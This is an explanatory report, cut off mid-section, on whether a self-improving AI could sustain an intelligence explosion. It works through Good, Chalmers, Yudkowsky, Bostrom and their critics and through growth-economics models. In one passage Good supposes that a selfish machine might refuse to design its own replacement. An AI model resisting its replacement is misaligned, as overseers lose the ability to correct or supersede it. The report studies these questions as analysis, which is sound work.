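# Intelligence explosion as a trajectory: whether a self-improving AI could keep gaining speed and keep to one direction

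## What is an intelligence explosion, and what do momentum and direction mean here?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). It would happen if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, which then did the next round of research. Once started, the rise would continue only if each improvement helped produce the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research, and if the improvements accumulated rather than cancelled out.

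The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Most later writers cite the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could produce better ones. He thought the result would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left people far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. People disagree about whether his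 conclusion follows from his premises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, later described the kind of machine that might do this. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave the name "seed AI" to a system that people design for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He contrasted it with processes he called weakly self-improving, such as human culture. Culture grows faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that acquire it stay much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its improvements would make the AI itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that the human programmers would do nearly all of the useful work in the early stages, and that the history of culture gave no grounds for assuming that a seed AI would grow at least exponentially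 at first, or at most exponentially later.

### Once round the loop

The AI systems that now help with AI research differ from the seed AI of the early literature. *Seed AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a program that keeps rewriting its own source code without human help. A present-day language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers that no programmer wrote. Engineers produce these numbers through training, in which a program runs the model on a huge number of examples or practice tasks and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's answers. A model does not rewrite these numbers in ordinary use, but it can help its makers train a different and better model.

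AI companies use compute, or computing power, to train models, run finished ones and test research ideas. Methods that need less compute to reach a given level of capability have higher algorithmic efficiency. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better methods made it 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026 to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers usually judge capability by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

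Suppose a company has a working model and wants the next one to learn more from the same compute. The model reads published research and suggests changes to the training method. It writes the code for each change, launches small trial runs, and compares the results on a few benchmarks. Most of the ideas fail. The company's researchers review the ones that worked, choose some, and combine them with new data, part of which the current model may have written. They then produce the successor with a full training run, which is the expensive step. The company tests the successor and gives it the same job, where it should suggest better changes or waste fewer trials.

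One trip round this loop is a development cycle, and the time it takes is the generation time, a term from Ord's (2026) analysis of how fast such a process could go, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord gives examples of AI doing separate parts of the work. By 2016 researchers had used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and by 2022 they had used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which makes up much of the computation in neural networks. More recently, AI systems have written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, add analyzing research papers and generating training data. They argue that future systems might cover the whole cycle, from choosing research questions to refining the finished system.

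A program that edits its own code could, in principle, run the new version at once, but a company whose models help build the next model has to wait for a training run, find the chips and data for it, and get people to agree to it. The new model is also a separate system from the old one, so what improves "itself" is the whole arrangement of staff, models, code and machines. Ord applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to both cases, whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it. This report uses the term in the same broad sense, to mean that AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

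In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the term more strictly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic added that "We are not there yet", although it and other companies report that their models are doing a growing share of the research. At the other extreme, Cunningham and colleagues point out that some definitions require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, which would include almost any technology in human history.

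The broad definition leaves room for disagreement about what is happening now. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Spreadsheets speed up the work of people who design software, including spreadsheets, but nobody expects them to cause an intelligence explosion. Both groups can accept the same description of a working day at an AI company, but they disagree about how strongly the improvement in one model carries over into the next.

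AI systems are easy to copy, which is one reason to expect a stronger effect from AI than from spreadsheets. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by a large group of researchers, estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and that workforce could grow again as the AI systems built better successors.

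### Three senses of "intelligence explosion"

Good did not say how fast an intelligence explosion would go or whether it would reach a limit. He said only that machines would design better machines and that human intelligence would end up far behind. His description fits an explosion that takes a century as well as one that takes a weekend.

GovAI describes an intelligence explosion as a period in which "years of AI progress are compressed into months or less". Those years are measured at the pace of progress before the explosion. If AI systems made three years' worth of progress in three months, they would be improving twelve times as fast as before. This would count as an intelligence explosion even if the faster pace did not last forever.

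Cunningham and colleagues use a far stricter definition, under which an intelligence explosion happens "When AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time." Suppose a capability doubles after twelve months, again after six more, then after three, and so on, with each wait half as long as the one before. The waits add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This is called singular growth here. It is a property of an equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use such equations typically think that something will intervene first, and that the equation may still describe a large part of the rise before then.

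Whether an intelligence explosion has happened can depend on the definition used. Suppose automated research produced five years' worth of progress in four months and then stalled. GovAI's definition would count that as an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues' would not, because nothing went to infinity. Under Good's definition, the answer would depend on how far ahead of people the machines were when progress stalled.

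This report uses "intelligence explosion" in GovAI's sense, meaning that years of AI progress happen in months or less because AI is doing the research. Of the three definitions, this is the most useful for judging real events, because people could observe it happening and it does not require a claim about infinity. It does not specify how long the process lasts. It covers both a burst that ends after a year and a rise that continues through many generations of AI systems, which would affect the world very differently.

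### Momentum and direction

Two terms, neither of them standard technical vocabulary, help to separate those outcomes. Writers on the subject use "momentum" loosely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, put an intelligence explosion among the outcomes that "can gather momentum once they begin". Here momentum means, more narrowly, that each gain speeds up later gains by more than rising difficulty slows them. Direction means that successive changes add up in the abilities that matter for further improvement.

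Four sequences of invented numbers illustrate the difference. Each row lists an AI system's scores on an ideal measure of AI research ability, at the start and after each of four development cycles. Every cycle takes the same time, and a one-point gain is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

| Sequence | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking gains | 100 | 140 | 160 | 170 | 175 |
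| Steady gains | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Accelerating gains | 100 | 110 | 130 | 170 | 250 |
| No net progress | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

With shrinking gains, each version is a better researcher than the one before it, and the loop is real. But the remaining improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Each gain is half the size of the last, so the score would never pass 180. With steady gains, the extra ability exactly offsets the extra difficulty. Only the accelerating sequence has momentum, with gains of 10, 20, 40 and then 80 points. It also starts the slowest of the four and only catches up with the shrinking sequence after three cycles, at 170, so a few early scores can be very weak evidence of which kind of process produced them.

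Another LessWrong entry, *Recursive self-improvement*, draws a similar contrast. A system that merely improves itself improves linearly, whereas one that improves its ability to make improvements gets exponentially more from each step. This contrast ignores the difficulty of making further improvements. The system with shrinking gains also improves its ability to improve, but it still slows down.

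Acceleration alone does not prove momentum either. A company that doubles its research staff and buys ten times as many chips may well speed up, possibly with no help from its models. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues define a stricter condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. They also judge acceleration by the percentage growth rate. The accelerating sequence meets that part of the condition because its growth per cycle rises from 10% to about 47%. In the steady sequence, growth per cycle falls from 20% to 12.5%, so it slows down by this measure.

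The sequence without net progress fails for another reason. Its changes are 20 points each, the same as in the steady sequence, but every second change undoes the one before. For example, a new training method might make the model better at writing code but worse at telling a good experiment from a lucky one, and the next version might restore the judgement but lose the gain in coding. Each cycle uses compute and effort and fixes something, but after four cycles the system is back where it began.

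In practice, a developer can't see the true scores, so they can't simply throw away the versions that got worse. They rely on an evaluator, which is whatever judges whether a change is an improvement. It may be a test suite, a mathematical proof, the model's own opinion or a person. If the evaluator measures the wrong thing, its scores can climb while the ability that matters goes up and down.

The abilities that matter here are the ones the self-improvement loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at the wider range of work that the economy values. That would limit the effect on the rest of the world, but the process would still have direction in the sense meant here if the benchmark gains reflected real research ability. They also raise the possibility that AI advances quickly at some kinds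 of algorithmic improvement and not at others. This is more serious for the loop, because the work the systems could not do would then limit progress.

A process can have direction without momentum, as the shrinking and steady sequences do. Momentum without direction is also possible, since AI systems could run experiments at an ever faster rate while the changes they made kept cancelling out. Direction is also separate from a system's goals, which could shift while the system became a steadily better researcher from one version to the next, or stay the same while its abilities failed to improve.

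## Does Good's argument show that the gains would continue?

The lines below set out Good's 1965 argument. The fourth is not in his text, but his conclusion depends on it.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Each new machine can in turn design a better one, and the improvements stay large enough to add up to an explosion.
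5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Part of line 4 follows too, as the philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that designs better than people do can design something more intelligent than any machine people could make. If people made that machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as a more intelligent machine is always a better designer.

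Good's argument supports the claim that each machine can design a better one, but not the claim that each improvement will be as large as the last. The gains could shrink, as they do in the previous section's sequence, which rises at every step but never passes 180.

Good had been more cautious in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", although he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organize, and whether a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement. He also guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One to match a human baby would cost many times more, he thought, but getting from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.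 If he was right, improvements would become cheaper near the human level, which would help to fill the gap in line 4. He gave little evidence for this guess, and he expected all this to happen by about 1978.

### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers divides the climb into three levels. AI, in his terms, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has one premise for each level:

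1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he is defending a slower process than many people imagine. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

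Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate on a computer. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that its makers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but parents can't get cleverer children by getting better at reproduction. Brain emulation has a similar drawback, since beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The premise therefore suits present-day language models well, since they are made by machine learning.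 But an extendible method only makes the next step likely, and an explosion may need dozens of steps.

Chalmers gets the later steps from what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some measure of this capacity and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% better than its makers, so the best machine it can build is at least 10% better than the best they could build. That second machine scores at least 121, and the third at least 133.1. At this rate the score passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations.

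Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might lead to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. The score would then level off at about 121, which the proportional sequence reaches in two generations. Both sequences begin with the same machine, and Good's argument doesn't establish which one would follow.

The proportionality thesis is therefore the premise that supports continued gains. Chalmers needs it to hold for only one type of AI, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

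The question of direction arises when he restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. He supposes that some ability, G, perhaps programming ability, amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. He also supposes that people care about another ability, H, for its own sake, such as scientific reasoning, and that H rises if G rises far enough. The loop has direction only if successive systems have more and more G, whether or not H rises too.

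Chalmers mostly guarantees a constant direction by definition, because he considers only sequences in which each system has more G than its maker. A real developer has to find such a sequence by telling good successors from bad ones. Suppose a company can build a better model but chooses a worse one because its tests are misleading. The company is motivated and nothing outside is stopping it, so its mistake isn't a defeater in Chalmers's sense and has to count as a lack of capacity. The capacity in the proportionality thesis must then include good judgement as well as good ideas, and the thesis is harder to satisfy than it looks because both have to improve from one generation to the next.

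Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three classes, of which only the last consists of defeaters.

| Class | What would go wrong | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence is near an upper limit, people cannot take the first step, or returns diminish | Diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these, but there is some plausibility in the proportionality thesis |
| Correlation | The self-amplifying ability grows without the abilities people care about | An open question, though he expects enough abilities to rise together |
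| Manifestation | Disasters, scarce resources, disinclination or deliberate prevention stop systems from building better successors | The most serious class, with disinclination and prevention the likeliest causes |

His direct evidence against diminishing returns is thin. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing of importance.

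The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the Turing example is a single observation from the early days of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns would hold up through a long process of self-improvement. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, and that Turing's machines had any design ability. Chalmers's best defence is that he needs the thesis to hold for only a limited number of generations. This more modest claim may be true, but one example from the start of the sequence is still very weak evidence about the fortieth generation.

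### Estimating the returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the missing premise as a quantity that people might estimate. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gets when it uses its thinking to obtain faster computers or better algorithms for itself.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the uranium pile a little at a time. At first the neutron level rose after each pull and then flattened. Once k reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction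 down 28 minutes later. A self-improvement loop without momentum would resemble the earlier stage, when each pull raised the neutron level but a further rise needed another pull. He offered the pile as an illustration and warned against treating it as evidence about AI.

He then described three possible outcomes for AI, depending on k. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many computing problems, each equal improvement takes many times more work than the last. If ability grew with the logarithm of work, a million units of work would yield six units of ability, and reinvesting those six would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. If k is far above 1, an AI can improve itself rapidly by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

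Yudkowsky's evidence against the fizzle comes from human evolution. The evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection. He admitted that this version was heavily simplified. In a summary of the work, he also cautioned against using brain size to estimate how much intelligence a larger brain adds. He read the growth in brain size as a sign that larger brains had become more useful to their owners, presumably because the wiring had improved.

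The evolutionary record is some evidence that improving intelligence did not get steeply harder on the way to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about improvements beyond that level. It also contains no example of the loop itself, in which each intelligence designs a better one, because human brains improved through natural selection.

Yudkowsky's argument about the loop itself rests on his earlier contrast between human culture, which leaves brains much the same, and an AI that can improve its own mind. He expects such an AI's abilities to grow much faster than human civilization has. The contrast is a good reason to expect AI to get more from the same discoveries than people did. How long that advantage would last depends on how quickly further discoveries become harder, which Yudkowsky acknowledged nobody understood well.

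### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put these two influences into a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad and Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, both give it as the centre of his argument:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If an AI does all of its own research, its optimization power may grow in step with its intelligence. In that case, the outcome depends on recalcitrance. In the invented example below, the AI starts with a score of 100 and improves by 10 points a month.

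| What happens to recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | Monthly gain at 100 | At 200 | At 400 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It halves | 10 | 40 | 160 | Singular |
| It stays the same | 10 | 20 | 40 | Exponential |
| It rises by 41% | 10 | 14 | 20 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential |
| It doubles | 10 | 10 | 10 | Linear |
| It quadruples | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | Slowing |

The monthly gain increases in the first three rows, but the percentage growth rate rises only in the first. Bostrom used an assumption like the one in the first row for his most dramatic example. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

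Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. He supposed that, with software advances included, a system's capacity would double every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If the same effort produces larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling.

Thorstad disputes both parts of this. Effort was not constant, since the research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors also doesn't measure intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

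The rise in effort weakens Good's argument less than it seems to. Transistor counts rose by a factor of millions while effort per doubling rose by a factor of 18, so the effort needed for one extra transistor still fell enormously. Thorstad's objection depends on how hardware translates into intelligence. Recalcitrance rose eighteenfold if each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, but it fell if intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. We can't tell from the history of chips which row of the table applies, because that history doesn't include a measure of intelligence.

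Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including more hardware, larger bodies of training data and quick improvements to the first brain emulations. Thorstad grants that these could produce real gains but sees no reason to think they would last. He gives less weight to Bostrom's suggestion that a single software insight might lead straight to superintelligence, which he regards as restating the hope without giving evidence.

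### Would improvements get too hard?

Recalcitrance could also rise. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for the rest. He calculated that if recalcitrance and optimization power both increase linearly with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear, as in the fourth row of the table, and there is no explosion. Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance, although Thorstad notes that Bostrom expected diminishing returns for brain emulations.

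However, rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it rises at least as fast as the effort available to overcome it, and in the third row it doesn't. Benthall chose the rate of increase rather than estimating it from evidence, and he called his argument "not a decisive argument" against an explosion. His model shows that momentum can fail even when an AI puts more and more effort into improving itself. The reply leaves momentum possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

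Thorstad gives evidence that discoveries become harder to make over time. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries would still be the hard ones.

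These figures show what happens to a fixed amount of research effort, and Thorstad limits his claim to that case. In a self-improvement loop, the effort is not fixed. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also makes the AI twice as productive. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. His evidence therefore makes the premise harder to satisfy but doesn't refute it. Whether the premise holds depends on the actual numbers, which the next section covers.

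He also objects that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each case computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If AI research works the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

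Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Also, Thorstad's examples concern computing power, whereas a self-improving AI could find better methods as well. These replies weaken the objection, but they don't establish the proportionality thesis or show which scale, if any, measures the ability to do AI research.

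Thorstad's general argument is that fast growth often stops, so anyone who predicts that it will continue through many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 a well-known model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

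This demand is fair for the hypothesis Thorstad is attacking, which requires acceleration to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An intelligence explosion in this report's sense requires much less, so a short burst could count as one even if Thorstad is right about sustained growth.

Benthall also argues that there are limits to how much a system can improve its own predictions. Its calculations can become more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to revise the assumptions it held before seeing any data, and it can get more data only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that changes to algorithms alone could not cause an explosion.

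Benthall's argument is most persuasive against a lone program that rewrites its code on a fixed computer. An AI company can also buy more chips and collect more data, and Benthall accepts that the recalcitrance of both depends on the surroundings. The existence of a limit also doesn't show that it is close, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought human intelligence near the maximum. Momentum is therefore still possible for the wider loop that includes the company, but it depends on supplies of hardware and data that the AI may not control.

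### Does a better mind do enough on its own?

The AI researcher François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" objects mainly that intelligence depends on its surroundings. According to the summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists and described the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He held that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that much of that intelligence resides in civilization. On this view, a better artificial brain would soon be limited by everything around it. Mind Matters (2018) reported that Chollet expected intelligence to keep increasing with civilization and AI, but at a linear pace.

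Chollet also mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered that this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. The comparison is strong, because a chimpanzee that grows up among people does not become a scientist, so brains clearly matter. The reply also pointed out that much of what people could do in 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. That example supports Chollet's view at least as much, since human brains had hardly changed in 500 years and most of the difference came from accumulated knowledge and tools.

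A better answer is to apply the premise to the AI and its environment together. Chalmers lists an ever more sophisticated environment among the ways to raise human intelligence, and if Chollet is right that intelligence resides partly in the environment, improving the environment increases intelligence. AI companies already improve software tools, training data and computers along with their models, so self-improvement is possible even on Chollet's account. But this doesn't show that the gains would continue, because parts of the environment may improve much more slowly than the models do.

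A related objection, associated with the economist Robin Hanson, is that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in late 2008, and in his 2013 report Yudkowsky attributes a rough version of this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the summary was fair. On this view, no single person or machine contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-level AI would not change that. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people reinvested their gains. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, with no one system racing ahead of the rest.

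Yudkowsky replies, as he did about civilization, that AI systems could use their gains to build better brains, which people could not do. The ability to copy an AI also weakens the claim that any one AI must be insignificant. GovAI estimates that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, which suggests that copies of a single company's model might do a large share of all AI research. Neither point shows that improvements would stay large enough for that company to keep accelerating.

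Even if Hanson is right about how innovation spreads, the economy as a whole could still have momentum. He predicted that with machine intelligence the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. Growth at that speed could produce an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense, but each company would depend on improvements made by thousands of others.

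## When does each improvement speed up the next?

Economists have studied the race between research effort and rising difficulty for decades, because it affects how fast any technology improves. Several recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

*rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here A is the level of technology, which in models of AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) stand for two problems that slow research down.

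λ describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers speed progress up by only 41%, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. The standard models keep λ the same for a hundred researchers and for a hundred million. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, since extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks and do them at the same time. The objection matters for AI in particular, because automation could multiply the number of researchers enormously. Its author still thinks that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

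β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%. If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find, and the same researchers could keep A growing exponentially for ever.

There is good evidence that β is above 0 in most fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined various industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their example is the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double the density of computer chips, which Thorstad used against Bostrom. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the test of whether ideas are getting harder to find. For instance, the effort needed for each extra transistor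 fell. But percentage growth is the right benchmark for momentum in this equation, because the supply of AI researchers grows in proportion to A.

With human researchers, a β above 0 means that steady growth requires more and more people. According to Ord, Jones attributed the extra researchers to exponential population growth, which better technology had made possible. AI could supply extra researchers much faster than population growth did.

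### Putting AI researchers into the equation

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute. If A doubles, each system needs half as much compute, so twice as many fit on the same chips. AI labour is then compute multiplied by A. Replacing L with this product gives:

*rate of change of A = δ × compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

The percentage growth rate of A rises over time if the exponent 1+λ−β is greater than 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. Doubling A also doubles the AI workforce, and the larger workforce must speed research up by more than the doubling of A makes it harder. This is the condition for momentum if we count gains in doublings, as growth economists usually do. If λ is slightly smaller than β, A still rises by a larger amount each month, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

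The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total for five | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 times as long | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4, 5.2 | 41 months | 56 months |
| 0 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months | 120 months |
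| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 95 months | 363 months |

Five doublings make the AI 32 times as efficient, and ten make it about a thousand times as efficient. The three cases are hard to tell apart at first, since the first two doublings take about 22, 24 and 27 months. But ten doublings take less than five years in the top row and more than thirty years in the bottom row.

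If the doublings in the top row continued forever, they would all fit into 64 months, so this is singular growth. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a more general version of the threshold. If capability's growth rate is at least proportional to capability raised to a power p greater than 1, capability reaches infinity by a date given by their formula. In the example, p is 1.3 and the formula also gives 64 months. If the growth rate is at most proportional to capability, capability never reaches infinity.

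However, momentum doesn't always lead to singular growth. In Ord's example, a quantity A grows at a rate of A × log A. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Models based on Jones's equation exclude this case because they allow only powers of A.

The equation also leaves out intelligence. The AI systems in it become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but none becomes a better researcher. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the rest of the equation is right, including the assumption that a million extra copies would find useful work. Eth and Davidson include intelligence by counting a capability improvement as a doubling if it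 raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This makes the equation more complete but A much harder to measure.

### Two quantities called r

Writers on this subject use r for two different quantities. For Ord, r is the exponent 1+λ−β. For Eth and Davidson, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which corresponds to λ/β in Jones's equation. Both have a threshold of 1, because both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Away from that threshold, their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5 for Ord and 2 for Eth and Davidson.

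Eth and Davidson explain their version with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six and the third needs 18, so the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down, and r is about 0.63. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three and takes 1.5 months. Progress speeds up, and r is about 1.7. At the threshold, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

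It would be surprising if r were exactly 1 by chance. But Eth and Davidson suggest people might hold progress near this point by adding barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow.

The ratio λ/β shows whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ−β determines how quickly it accelerates. For example, the ratio is 2 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before in the first case, and 87% as long in the second.

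The ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it before AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, from 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings, so the ratio is about 5.

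Bloom and colleagues found that chip research has become much harder, yet its ratio is far above the threshold. If the number of chip designers had grown in proportion to chip density, the equation would predict rapid acceleration. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had earlier modelled this idea, with AI labour speeding up Moore's law. The chip figures don't give the ratio for AI software, but they show that "ideas are getting harder to find" is too vague to rule out momentum, which depends on how much harder ideas become to find with each doubling.

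### Adding up the loops

In Jones's equation with AI labour, a 1% gain in efficiency increases the effective research workforce by 1%. In practice, the increase may be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, the current level of efficiency affects how easy it is to improve efficiency further. The elasticity of this loop is 1−β in Jones's equation. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better efficiency makes AI more capable, which speeds up research.

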